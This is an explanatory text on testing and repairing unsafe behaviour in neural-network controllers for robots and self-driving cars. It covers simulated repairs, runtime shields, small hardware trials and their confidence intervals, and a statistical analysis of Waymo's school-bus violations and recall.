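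The researchers also ran an untargeted control that drew its examples uniformly from all states. On the pendulum, the control needed 1,934 rounds on average, compared with 1,563 for the boxes, but its training runs varied by several hundred rounds. On the robot arm, it produced no certificate in 5,000 rounds, while the boxes needed 2,129. One likely reason is that errors become rare as training goes on, so uniform draws from a six-variable space find few of them.

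This experiment meets the first condition well, and the verifier's proof is stronger than any fresh search. But the experiment doesn't measure a failure rate. Every finished certificate has an empty unsafe region, whichever method produced it, so the machine is provably as safe inside a small certified region as inside a large one. The larger region lets the machine use more of the safe states. The proof is about a neural network's approximation of how the machine moves under the backup controller, so the guarantee applies to a real machine only to the extent that the approximation is accurate.

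### Repairs that change safe behaviour

A controller that learns from its failures can also start to behave differently where it was already safe. Zhou, Gao and colleagues showed this with a simulated car in *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair*. A network had learned from a person's driving to keep to the middle of the lane at 8 metres per second, and it steered well round a roundabout. The researchers then placed a frictionless patch on the road. The car slid out of its lane and the network kept driving outside it, breaking the safety rule that a car must return to its lane within five seconds of leaving it.

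They first paired the network with a safety controller, which uses a simple model of the car to predict several steps ahead and takes over when the network's next action would make breaking the rule unavoidable. They then tried two kinds of repair to make the network rely on the controller less.

The simple repair records the combined behavior of the network and the safety controller, trains the network to imitate it, and repeats both steps until the safety controller no longer intervenes, which took five rounds of ten runs each.

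The second repair tries to keep the network as close as possible to the original. It starts from the simply repaired network and its safe runs, and adjusts each run so that the actions come closer to those the original network would have chosen, while every state remains safe. The network then trains on the adjusted runs. The quantity to reduce is

J = Σ ½ ‖π₀(x) − π(x)‖²

where π₀(x) is the original network's action in state x, π(x) is the repaired network's action, and the sum covers all the states in the recorded runs. This took another 25 rounds.

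| Controller | Average speed | Lowest speed | Average distance from middle of lane | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no ice | 8.0 m/s | 7.1 m/s | 0.27 m | 11.9 s |
| Original, ice | 8.0 m/s | 5.2 m/s | 1.7 m | 12.6 s |
| Original with safety controller, ice | 7.1 m/s | 1.2 m/s | 0.81 m | 13.6 s |
| Simple repair, ice | 7.5 m/s | 2.4 m/s | 1.1 m | 13.2 s |
| Repair close to the original, ice | 7.9 m/s | 5.2 m/s | 0.63 m | 12.4 s |

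Both repaired networks satisfied the safety rule without help from the safety controller. But when Zhou and colleagues removed the ice, the network with the simple repair steered towards the centre of the roundabout and briefly crossed the inner edge of the lane. They suspect it had learned to steer inwards where the ice had been. The other repaired network stayed close to the middle of the lane.

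If one trip in 1,000 met ice at that place, the car would leave its lane on one trip in 1,000 with the original network and on almost every trip with the simply repaired one. The repaired network's brief crossings don't break the safety rule, which allows five seconds to return. A verifier that checked only this rule could report that the repair had eliminated the unsafe region, although the car now drove worse on nearly all its trips.

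In a second experiment, a car with a weak engine has to roll back to gather speed before it can reach the top of a hill. A trained network did this in 83.8 steps on average. The researchers then added a speed limit at the top, which the network exceeded every time. With the simple repair, the car reached the top in 89.3 steps, and with the repair that stayed close to the original network, it took 84.9. The closer repair kept to the speed limit and avoided 80% of the delay that the simple repair added.

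Driving without the ice was a useful check for whether the repairs caused harm in other conditions, and the results changed the assessment of the simple repair, but the test covered only the same roundabout. Zhou and colleagues did not test ice in other places, compare the repairs with extra training on ordinary driving, or measure a failure rate over many trips.

### Blocking the region at run time

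A runtime shield changes what the machine does without changing the network, so the network's violation rate stays the same even if the shield prevents every failure.

Marzari, Trotti and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Control Barrier Function via Probabilistic Enumeration for Safe Reinforcement Learning Navigation*, built a shield from enumerated unsafe regions:

1. While a network learns to navigate by trial and error, they record the sensor readings at which its actions led to collisions.
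2. After training, they write a safety property for the neighbourhood of each of these readings.
3. They use ε-ProVe to find the unsafe boxes within each neighbourhood.
4. While the robot drives, the shield checks each command. If the command is unsafe, the shield calculates the smallest change to the speed and turning rate that makes it safe.

The check uses a control barrier function, a formula that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the border:

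h = (distance to the obstacle)² − (safety margin)²

The margin depends on a minimum set by hand and on where the robot is in relation to the enumerated areas. A command is acceptable if

dh/dt + αh ≥ 0

so h may fall quickly when it is large but only slowly when it is close to zero. For example, suppose the margin is 0.5 metres, α is 1 per second and the robot drives straight at an obstacle. At a distance of 1 metre, h is 0.75 and falls at twice the robot's speed, so the shield allows at most 0.375 metres per second. At 0.6 metres it allows about 0.09, and at 0.5 metres the robot has to stop or turn.

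The researchers tested the shield on a simulated indoor robot and a simulated boat that monitors water quality. They trained networks in three ways, two of which penalised collisions, but networks of all three kinds still collided. With the shield, none collided in tests of 100 runs. By the rule of three, the collision rate for such a test is therefore below 3% with 95% confidence. The shield also increased the number of runs that reached the goal, partly by helping robots that had stopped moving in open space.

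They then tested the three best networks from one training method on a real indoor robot over ten runs. The shield reduced collisions from 24.9% to zero and raised the success rate from 72.7% to 100%. These percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of runs out of 10 or 30, so it is unclear how the researchers averaged them. If there were ten shielded runs, the true collision rate could still be as high as 26%, or 10% if there were 30.

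The shield almost certainly prevented collisions, but the enumerated regions may not have been necessary. A barrier function with a fixed margin around every obstacle would also slow the robot as it approached one. Marzari and colleagues do not report testing such a shield, so the experiment doesn't show how much the enumeration contributed.

They also don't give travel times or path lengths, which would show how much the shield reduces performance. In the icy roundabout experiment, which did report speeds, the safety controller reduced the car's average speed from 8.0 to 7.1 metres per second and its lowest speed from 5.2 to 1.2. It also took 0.39 seconds to calculate an action, compared with 0.0003 seconds for the network. The car needs a new command every 0.03 seconds, so on the researchers' computer the safety controller was 13 times too slow for a real car.

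Zhou and colleagues also calculated how much a safety controller could cost in theory. If a run has H steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the original network is the best possible for the task, the average extra cost is at most

ε₁H + ε₂(H − 1) + ε₃H(H − 1)/2

where ε₁, ε₂ and ε₃ are the probabilities of at least one, two and three interventions in a run. The last term grows with the square of the length of the run, which suggests that frequent switching can be expensive. But the bound is very loose. For a run of 400 steps, about the length of the roundabout drive, it exceeds the highest possible cost as soon as 0.5% of runs have three interventions.

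Clement and colleagues turned one of their certificates into a shield for a one-tenth-scale race car. The shield predicts the next state and lets the ordinary controller act if that state is certified. Otherwise it switches to the backup controller, or brakes if the car has already left the certified region. The table shows the results of five simulated runs with random obstacles.

| Controller | Runs with a collision | Steps on which the shield or backup acted |
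|---|---|---|
| Ordinary controller | 5 of 5 | 0% |
| Backup controller alone | 4 of 5 | 100% |
| Ordinary controller with shield | 0 of 5 | 58% |

Because there were only five runs, the collision rate with the shield could still be as high as 45%. The shield also overrode the ordinary controller on more than half of all steps. A physical model car then drove round six obstacles on a racetrack without a collision, but this was more a demonstration than a measurement.

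The backup controller collided in four runs, although the proof covers it. The proof applies only to certified states and assumes that the free space on each side of the car stays constant, but an obstacle can suddenly narrow it. The simulation also included a steering delay of 0.11 seconds. Part of the shield's success may therefore come from braking or from the ordinary controller's planned route around the obstacles, rather than from the certificate.

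A shield can also use a written description of the unsafe region. Gupta and colleagues gave a language model the list of failure modes and asked it to watch for them. In one simulated run, it recognised a glass door that the robot had mistaken for an opening, and a conventional route planner took over in time. The researchers give no collision rate for the language model and planner together, but they tested the warnings on dashcam videos, using a list of failure modes drawn from other crash videos.

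| Language model's instructions | Crashes it warned of | False alarms on safe videos |
|---|---|---|
| Without the list of failure modes | 42.8% | 14.7% |
| With the list | 71.4% | 27.5% |

The list helped the model catch more crashes, but it nearly doubled the false alarms. The scores imply that about half of the test videos showed a crash or a near miss, and such events are far rarer on real roads. If one video in 10,000 showed one, the model would give about 3,900 false alarms for every crash it caught with the list, and about 3,400 without it. A car that braked at every warning would then brake needlessly thousands of times, and each of those stops could cause a rear-end collision.

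## Trials on physical machines

A simulator leaves out or simplifies many details, such as the slope of a road or the delay between a command and the wheels turning. A setting that fails in simulation may therefore be safe on a real machine, and one that passes may fail. Engineers can use trials on hardware to check for these differences and to test whether a real machine works better after they have trained its network to avoid an unsafe region. But each trial takes minutes of people's time, while a simulated one takes a fraction of a second of computing, so many experiments include only a few dozen hardware trials.

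### A hesitating pedestrian on a test track

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, used a simulator to choose tests for a real self-driving car. In their scenario, the car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian crosses the road, stops partway and then walks on. Three variables describe it:

- how long after the car's start the pedestrian sets off (7 to 15 seconds)
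- how far the pedestrian walks before stopping (4 to 7 metres)
- how long the pause lasts (1 to 3 seconds)

The safety property requires the centre of the car to stay more than 2.5 metres from the centre of the pedestrian. The front bumper is 2.1 metres from the car's centre, so a pedestrian directly ahead at the 2.5-metre limit is almost touching it. The side of the car is 0.95 metres from the centre, so a violation at the side may not be a near-collision.

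The researchers simulated 1,294 settings drawn uniformly from these ranges, and 2% violated the property. From a plot of the results, they picked seven settings to test on the track. Two were unsafe, three were safe but close to unsafe ones, and two were surrounded only by safe settings. They left out a second group of unsafe settings, with long delays before the pedestrian set off, because the track equipment could not easily reproduce them.

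The trials took place at GoMentum Station, a test site in California. The car was a Lincoln running Apollo 3.5, an open-source driving system. A motor pulled a platform carrying a pedestrian dummy across the road.

| Result in simulation | Settings | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, close to unsafe settings | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Safe, surrounded by safe settings | 2 | 5 | 0 |

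The car hit the dummy in one of the five unsafe runs in the first row. If the simulated results were unrelated to the results on the track, at least five of the six unsafe runs would fall in the first row less than 1% of the time. So the simulator was clearly somewhat useful for finding real failures.

It is much less clear how many real failures the simulator missed. One of the 15 runs from settings that passed in simulation was unsafe, and such settings make up 98% of the scenario. If they all failed at that rate, their unsafe runs would make up 6.5% of all runs across the scenario, compared with 1.25% for settings that failed in simulation. About five in six unsafe runs would then come from settings that had passed. The true share is probably lower, because the one unsafe run came from a setting chosen for being close to unsafe ones. But five safe runs from the other two settings are too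 few to rule out a share that high.

Runs of the same setting also differed widely. In one setting, the closest distance between the car and the pedestrian was 4.8 metres in simulation but ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres in five track runs. This was partly because the researchers started the dummy by hand when a countdown ended. GPS errors could also shift the car's starting position, and Apollo ran on different computers in the car and in the simulation.

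To find out how much of the gap came from the simulator, Fremont and colleagues worked out the settings the track runs had actually achieved and simulated those. They compared the car's paths using the Skorokhod distance, which measures the worst mismatch between two paths in position or timing. For four track runs, the average distance between the real path and five simulated ones was between 5 and 11, in units of metres and seconds, while the simulated paths differed from one another by only 1 to 4. The simulated car also turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator handled a slight uphill slope poorly. The researchers conclude that their simulator is not yet accurate enough to support guarantees about the real car.

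They also replayed the six unsafe runs to look for causes. Before the collision, Apollo had failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In another run, it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the other four, it kept switching between giving way and going first. If these diagnoses are right, retraining the detection network would have addressed only one of the six runs, although that one was the collision.

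### A small car and its virtual copy

A model car is cheaper to crash than a full-size one, so researchers can run more tests with it. In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) compared a 1:16 scale car on an 11-metre indoor track with a virtual copy of both. They used three neural network designs that steer from camera images. Every network first drove 50 laps without leaving the track.

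The researchers then altered the camera images while the car drove. They used 19 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and artificial fog, each at five strengths. In other runs, they added an attack pattern calculated to make the network steer to one side. They carried out 642 one-lap runs, half of them physical. In the table, a run counts as failed if the car left the track, even if it came back.

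| Change to the images | Runs in each environment | Failed, virtual | Failed, physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 60 | 75% | 72% |
| Blur | 75 | 72% | 83% |
| Artificial weather | 60 | 93% | 88% |
| Brightness, contrast or colour | 45 | 60% | 84% |
| Lower image quality | 45 | 33% | 22% |
| All corruptions | 285 | 69% | 72% |
| Attack pattern | 36 | 89% | 61% |

The overall failure rates under corruption were almost the same in simulation and on the physical track, but the simulator underestimated failures from changes in light and overestimated failures from attacks. Failures were also more serious on the physical track, where the car left the track for good in 67% of the corrupted runs, compared with 53% in simulation.

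Some of these differences may come from the networks rather than the simulator. Stocco and colleagues trained a separate network for each environment, using laps driven there. The two networks had the same design but different weights, so they could have failed at different rates even in the same environment. The study also added fog and other corruptions to the images digitally in both environments, so the physical trials did not test how a car drives in real fog.

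Before any corruption, the physical and virtual networks gave steering commands with statistically indistinguishable distributions, but the cars' positions on the road differed. A test of the steering commands alone would have missed this difference. The physical car drove less smoothly and corrected its steering more often. The researchers suggest that noisier images and the delay before the car's mechanical parts respond may explain this.

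Stocco and colleagues also propose a way to run fewer physical trials. Of the tests that the car passes in simulation, engineers would repeat on the physical car only those in which the network was unusually uncertain. They measure uncertainty by switching off random parts of the network and seeing how much its steering changes. They report that this halves the number of physical tests, but engineers would miss any physical failures that the skipped tests would have revealed.

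### Adversarial training on a mobile robot

In *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021) tested whether shrinking an unsafe region helps a real machine. They built a wheeled robot that follows a person at a distance of about a metre. One network recognises the person's gestures from camera images and turns following mode on or off. A second network takes 541 distances from a laser scanner and chooses one of seven actions: stay still, or drive forward or backward while going straight, left or right.

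The researchers distinguish three kinds of error. Let L be the size of the network's error on an input, and let η be the largest acceptable error.

- **Transient error:** L is above η at one input but below η at every other input within a small distance ε.
- **Conditional error:** the average of L is above η in one part of the input space and below η in the rest.
- **Systematic error:** L is above η at every input.

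They trained the second network never to drive forward when something is less than 20 centimetres ahead. To do this, they defined sets of laser readings that indicate such an obstacle, and minimised

average error on the training examples + λ × average of the worst error in each set

where λ sets how much weight the safety rule gets. They calculated an upper bound on the worst error in each set, so the trained network comes with a proof that it obeys the rule there. They did this for three versions of the rule, each covering more readings than the one before, and tested each network on the robot in seven scenarios, such as driving around boxes or through a gate.

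| Readings covered by the safety rule | Accuracy on recorded data | Scenarios completed |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 84.7% | 7 of 7 |
| Three neighbouring distances under 20 cm, others up to 3 m | 76.8% | 5 of 7 |
| One distance under 20 cm, others up to 3 m | 73.4% | 4 of 7 |
| One distance under 20 cm, others up to 4 m | 53.2% | 0 of 7 |

Only the network with ordinary training completed all seven scenarios, although it was also the only one with a known unsafe region. The researchers constructed a laser reading that made it choose "forward" with a large object 10 centimetres ahead. Such readings evidently caused no failures in the scenarios, so removing the unsafe region brought no visible benefit there.

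However, a robot can fail a scenario without causing an accident, for example by refusing to enter a narrow hallway. Lechner and colleagues don't report how many failures involved a collision, so their results show that the safety rule made the robot less useful but don't show that the robot became more dangerous.

A theorem in the paper describes where the remaining errors should be. Training continues until the worst error inside the safety sets is at most some value δ. If the average error on the training examples is still above δ, the expected error must be at least as high outside the sets as inside. This follows almost directly from the assumptions. The researchers also argue that the new errors lie near the borders of the sets, assuming that training in one part of the input space doesn't affect distant parts. In the trials, the networks with the two looser rules failed only while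 driving forward, which fits this prediction. The researchers class these errors as conditional.

The researchers also gave the gesture network standard adversarial training. With training images altered by up to one step out of 255 per pixel, the robot misread two gestures over seven scenarios, the same number as with ordinary training. With changes of up to two steps, it misread 18, with at least one error in every scenario. The researchers class these errors as transient. The theory also predicts systematic errors, but they don't identify any in the trials.

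### The same question with newer training methods

In *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022) tested whether better training could avoid this loss. They tested 456 networks on three tasks, trying larger networks, vision transformers, a smoother replacement for ReLU, stronger limits on the size of the weights, and adversarial weight perturbation, which disturbs the network's weights as well as its inputs during training. They ran no new trials on a robot, but used the earlier ones to estimate the accuracy a robot needs.

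They conclude that the loss in ordinary accuracy still outweighs the gain in robustness by an order of magnitude. The results for the three tasks are more mixed than that.

In simulated driving, most networks with ordinary training completed all 200 runs in summer and winter conditions. None of the networks with the strongest adversarial training could drive safely. Adversarial training also made the networks drive worse in autumn conditions, which were not in their training data.

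For the robot that follows a person, a larger network raised accuracy under the middle safety rule from 76.3% to 78.5%. The same network reached 85.2% without a safety rule, so the rule still lowered accuracy by 6.7 points, about three times the gain from the larger network. No network with a safety rule reached the 80% that the robot seemed to need.

The gesture results were much better:

| Network | Training | Accuracy on new images | Accuracy under attack |
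|---|---|---|---|
| Small vision transformer | Ordinary | 94.1% | 0.8% |
| Large vision transformer | Ordinary | 85.9% | 20.8% |
| Large vision transformer | Adversarial, with weight perturbation | 88.9% | 89.7% |

Adversarial training made the large network more accurate both on normal images and under attack. The small network was the most accurate on normal images. The adversarially trained large network scored 5.2 percentage points lower than the small one on those images, but 88.9 points higher under attack.

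Whether this is a good exchange depends on how often attacks occur. If a is the share of images that an attacker has altered, the two networks make equally many errors when

5.2(1 − a) = 88.9a

which gives a = 5.5%. Below that, the small network with ordinary training makes fewer errors, and a robot that nobody attacks is better off with it. Above that, the adversarially trained one is better. This is only a rough figure, because the two accuracies come from different sets of images and the researchers used a single method of attack. A stronger attack might lower the 89.7%.

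### Four rounds of shirt folding

Engineers can also target the situations in which a robot fails by showing it how to recover. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HoloBrain-0 Technical Report*, did this with a two-armed robot that folds T-shirts. The robot's model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs arm movements. The researchers, who work at the Chinese company Horizon Robotics, first collected demonstrations with varied lighting, backgrounds and shirt positions. They then repeated four steps:

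1. Test the robot and group its failures by cause.
2. Recreate the situations in which it failed, with variations.
3. Record a person steering the robot out of each situation, usually in two or three seconds.
4. Add these recordings to the training data and train the model again.

Each round had 20 trials. The success rate rose from 0% to 35%, 50% and finally 75%. Each trial also received a score for how far it got, on a scale of 21 points.

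| Round | Succeeded | Stopped before the first fold | Stopped while folding | Stopped while stacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 5 |
| 2 | 7 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 10 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | 15 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

In round 3, six trials stopped after the shirt was folded but before it was on the pile. The researchers targeted this problem, and it did not occur in round 4. If the robot had not improved at this step, the chance of all six failures falling in round 3 would be only about 1%.

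The average score rose only from 80.5% to 81.4% between these rounds, although the robot failed less often in round 4. Lin and colleagues explain that a robot that fails while stacking has already earned most of the points. Three trials in round 4 also lowered the average by failing much earlier in the task. They scored 0 or 1, while the lowest score in round 3 was 7. These early failures could be chance, since three trials in round 2 also scored 0.

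The robot clearly improved over the four rounds, but no second robot received the same amount of ordinary demonstrations, so the experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from targeting. In the previous section's simulated office experiment, ordinary data produced 12 of the 28 points of improvement. In another test by Lin and colleagues, adding recordings of a different task (picking up assorted objects) raised the average success rate on seven simple tasks from 72.4% to 75.0%.

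It is also unclear how well the improvement carries over to new situations. The trials used a fixed set of starting positions, and the researchers used failures in these trials to decide which data to collect next. The robot may have improved more when starting from those positions than from others. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the robot still struggles with slippery fabrics such as silk and sometimes mistakes a partly folded shirt for a crumpled one.

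### How little ten or twenty trials can establish

The robot succeeded in 15 of 20 trials (75%) in the last round, and the exact 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is 51% to 91%. If the true rate were 51%, the robot would succeed 15 or more times in 2.5% of such tests, and if it were 91%, it would succeed 15 or fewer times in 2.5% of them. For small samples, this exact interval is more reliable than the approximate formula in the section on sampling.

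The table gives the same kind of interval for the failure rate. When there are no failures, it gives only an upper bound, calculated with the exact version of the rule of three.

| Failures | In 10 trials | In 20 trials |
|---|---|---|
| None | Up to 26% | Up to 14% |
| One | 0.3–45% | 0.1–25% |
| Half | 19–81% | 27–73% |

A machine that fails one time in eight could complete 20 trials without a failure. Chandra Shekar and colleagues drove only two J-turns with a real car. Two successes would still be compatible with a failure rate of up to 78%.

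Comparing two versions of a machine is even harder, because both failure rates are uncertain. Between rounds 3 and 4, the shirt-folding robot's success rate rose by 25 percentage points, with an approximate 95% interval from −4 to 54 points. The trials don't establish that the last round improved the overall success rate, although the rise from 0 to 15 successes over all four rounds is far too large to be chance. The robot that followed a person completed all seven scenarios with ordinary training and five with the loosest safety rule. If the two networks were equally good, there would be a 23% chance that both failures came from the second one. The drop from seven completed scenarios to zero under the strictest rule is convincing evidence of a difference.

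If retraining halves a failure rate from 20% to 10%, an engineer needs about 200 trials of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. Fremont and colleagues needed eight people for half a day to set up their track test and another half day for about 25 runs. At that pace, 400 runs would take eight people eight full days, plus setup. Detecting a drop from 2% to 1% would take about 2,300 trials of each version, or over 90 days.

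These calculations, like the rule of three, assume independent trials, but the 23 track runs came from only seven settings at one intersection. They provide less information about other settings than 23 independently drawn settings would. Repeating the same seven settings a thousand times would measure the failure rate in those settings very precisely, but not in untested ones, such as a pedestrian running.

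A single collision with the dummy proved that the real car had an unsafe region, and the engineers found a likely cause in the recording of that run.

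## Vehicles in public service: failures before and after a fix

A driverless taxi company collects data from millions of miles of driving, while a day on a test track produces a few dozen runs. After fixing a fault, the company can keep counting failures in ordinary traffic to see whether they stop. But the count has no control group, and the fleet, traffic and software all change during the counting period.

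Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has reported several faults and fixes to the American regulator. The best-documented case concerns school buses. All 50 states forbid drivers to pass a stopped school bus with its stop arm out. The corresponding safety property requires the car to stay still whenever a stopped bus has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. The unsafe region is every such situation in which the car drives on.

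### Buses in Atlanta and Austin

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car with no safety driver approached a stopped school bus from a side street in Atlanta. According to *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the car stopped at first, then steered around the front of the bus, near children getting off, and drove away past the stop arm on the other side. NHTSA, which regulates vehicle safety, learned of the incident from a news report and opened an investigation on 17 October. Because Waymo's fleet was covering about two million miles a week, NHTSA thought similar incidents had probably already happened.

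Austin's school district had better records because it had put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that Waymo told the district on 5 November that software updates had resolved the problem. By 20 November, the district had counted five more violations. It demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., but Waymo refused.

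Waymo began installing the update on 5 November and finished on 17 November. On 10 December, it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. Every one already had the new software, so none had to go to a garage. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company considered its fixes sufficient.

The violations continued. In the email *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo about 19 incidents that the district had documented by then. A district spokesperson quoted in The Truth About Cars' *Waymo Issues Recall Over Software Allowing For Illegal Maneuvers* reported a 20th citation by 1 December. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* gives the dates of the next four.

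| Date | Austin's total for the school year |
|---|---|
| 24 November 2025 | 19 |
| 1 December | 20 |
| 11, 13 and 19 December | 23 |
| 12 January 2026 | 24 |

In early December, the district lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot for a four-hour test with two cars, but violations followed that test too. The Independent's *Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin* describes a video from 19 December in which a car slows but does not fully stop while an adult and a child cross in front of it.

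### What went wrong inside the car

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to two parts of the software that worked badly together:

1. The cars have features that stop them from getting in the way of priority vehicles, including school buses.
2. A software release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do.
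3. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes concluded that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle.
4. It then drove on to clear the way, although the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

The features in the first step existed before August, but Waymo states that they caused this behaviour only after the predictions changed. An update to one part of the system therefore created an unsafe region in another. It is unclear from the filing whether the predictor is a neural network, or whether the August change came from retraining or new code.

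The fix gave staying still for a school bus priority over getting out of the way. Waymo mentions other improvements around school buses but no correction to the predictions. The cars may therefore still predict incorrectly whether they are blocking a bus, but no longer act on that prediction.

This fault does not seem to explain every violation. Waymo links it to 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November, but Austin alone had documented 19 incidents by 24 November. The first known event with this cause was on 22 September, whereas Austin's count starts in August and Atlanta's in May (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). Waymo's engineers found the fault while studying "increased rates" of illegal passes, which implies some had happened earlier.

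The violation on 12 January had a different immediate cause. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a human assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

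The software's first decision was safe, and the human assistant gave the wrong answer. But the software had sent the question to the assistant because it had not resolved it, and the car acted on the answer while the signals were still on. A safety property for the whole system, including the assistant, counts this as a violation, though one for the driving software alone might count it as correct because the car followed its instructions. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

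Waymo's cars may also have trouble recognizing warning lights. Waymo told FOX 7 that it had collected data with the district on "various light patterns and conditions", but it did not report that its cars had misread any lights. So the November update could have fixed the fault described in the recall while cars kept passing buses for other reasons.

### The recall query

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query on Waymo vehicles to determine whether the remedy for an earlier recall was adequate and what caused the later incidents. NHTSA reports that most of the incidents from its first investigation happened after 17 November 2025. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* puts the number of vehicles at 2,895, which is about three-quarters of Waymo's fleet according to EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*.

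This query was still open in early December 2026, and opening a query does not establish that the fix failed. Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had received no citations since March.

The incidents after 17 November show that the cars still had an unsafe region, but a majority of incidents coming after the fix doesn't show that it had no effect. If NHTSA's incidents began in August 2025 and school terms everywhere resemble Austin's, there were about 13 school weeks before the fix and about 35 between the fix and the query. At an unchanged weekly rate, 73% of the incidents would fall after the fix (35 of 48 weeks). If the fix had halved the rate, 57% still would.

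If, as Waymo replied, there were no incidents after March, then all the incidents after the fix happened within about 15 school weeks. That makes it harder to reconcile a majority of incidents coming after the fix with the fix having worked. If most incidents happened in those weeks, the weekly rate fell by at most 13% from its level before the fix. If the cars also met buses 50% more often in those weeks than before, the rate per encounter could have fallen by up to 42%.

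Both calculations depend on numbers that are not public. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post about the regulator's summary, reports that NHTSA marked the total as confidential. The summary lists eight Austin citations, while the district had counted 24 violations by January. NHTSA may also have counted incidents that never led to a citation.

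### What a before-and-after count needs

Calculating a failure rate first requires a measure of exposure, here the number of times the cars met a stopped school bus. In December 2025, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo for this number for every vehicle. Waymo has publicly given only a rough figure, "thousands of school bus encounters weekly", in a statement that Blad quotes. If there were 3,000 encounters a week, there would have been 27,000 between mid-September and 17 November, and the 12 citations would amount to one per 2,250 encounters. The true rate of illegal passes was probably higher, because many buses outside Austin may have had no cameras to record them.

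Mileage is a poor measure of how often a fleet encounters school buses. A fleet can double its mileage by driving more at night, when it meets none. The number of encounters can also change without any decision by the company. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin leaders urge drivers to be cautious as school starts* reports that in August 2026 the city's high school students began boarding at libraries, post offices and transit centres instead of at neighbourhood stops. Waymo's cars may pass these places more or less often than they passed the old stops.

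The comparison also requires that the same share of violations be detected before and after the fix. In Austin, a violation becomes a citation only after a camera records it, staff at the camera company select the footage and the district's police confirm the offence. If a city caught half of all violations before the fix and all of them afterwards, the count would double even if the cars behaved as before. News coverage could increase detection in this way where it depends on witnesses. Citation counts can also miss events, such as the first known case of the recalled fault, which Waymo discovered through its own monitoring and which led to no citation.

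Engineers also need the date of every update after the recall. Waymo releases new software regularly, so a car in April 2026 may have been running a much later version than the recall software. If violations stopped in March, a later update could be the reason. NHTSA therefore also asked in its letter for a dated list of all relevant changes since March 2020.

Incidents are better grouped by the software version in the car than by date, because cars with and without the update were on the road at the same time between 5 and 17 November. The cars still waiting for the update were a natural control group, with similar weather, school hours and cameras. Waymo could compare violations per encounter in the two groups, although 12 days may have produced too few violations for a clear answer. The recall filing does not include this comparison or show how many of the five violations after Waymo's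 letter of 5 November involved cars without the update.

### The test

Suppose engineers have counted n incidents and know that a share w of all exposure came after the fix. If the fix changed nothing, each incident falls after it with probability w. The chance that k or fewer of the n incidents fall after the fix is

Σ C(n, j) wʲ (1 − w)ⁿ⁻ʲ, for j from 0 to k

A small result is evidence that failures became rarer. The test is one-sided, meaning that it looks only for an improvement. When no incident falls after the fix, the formula reduces to (1 − w)ⁿ. With five incidents before and none after, the result depends heavily on exposure:

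| Share of exposure after the fix | Chance of none after, if nothing changed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 59% |
| 25% | 24% |
| 50% | 3.1% (1 in 32) |
| 75% | 0.1% (1 in 1,024) |

For Austin, we treat the first 19 violations as before the fix and the next five as after it. According to the term dates, there were about 13 school weeks before 17 November and five from then to 12 January, so w, the share of school weeks after the fix, is 5/18, or 28%. If the violation rate had not changed, we would expect 6.7 of the 24 violations to fall after the fix. The chance of five or fewer is 31%, so this is hardly any evidence that the fix made violations rarer.

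That result assumes that the cars met the same number of buses each week. If they met twice as many per week in the second period, for example because the fleet was growing, w would be 10/23, or 43%. The chance of five or fewer would then be only 1.8%, which would be fairly good evidence of an improvement. The encounter numbers that NHTSA requested could be used to check which assumption is closer to the truth.

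The same test supports part of Waymo's reply. Austin recorded five violations in the five weeks to 12 January, and there were about 20 school weeks from April to early November 2026. If Austin recorded no violations in those 20 weeks, the chance that all five would fall in the first five of the 25 weeks, had the rate not changed, is (5/25)⁵, or 1 in 3,125. Something probably improved after January. It could have been the software, the instructions to remote assistants or the routes the cars took. The November 2025 update cannot explain a change that came months later.

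This figure is somewhat weaker evidence than it appears, because Waymo started its count after the last citation, and any run without failures looks better if it starts just after a failure. The period before a fix has a similar problem. Engineers usually write a fix after an unusual cluster of failures, so the following months are likely to be quieter by chance alone.

The test also assumes independent incidents, but cars that run the same software can fail together in the same place on the same morning.

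### Other Waymo recalls

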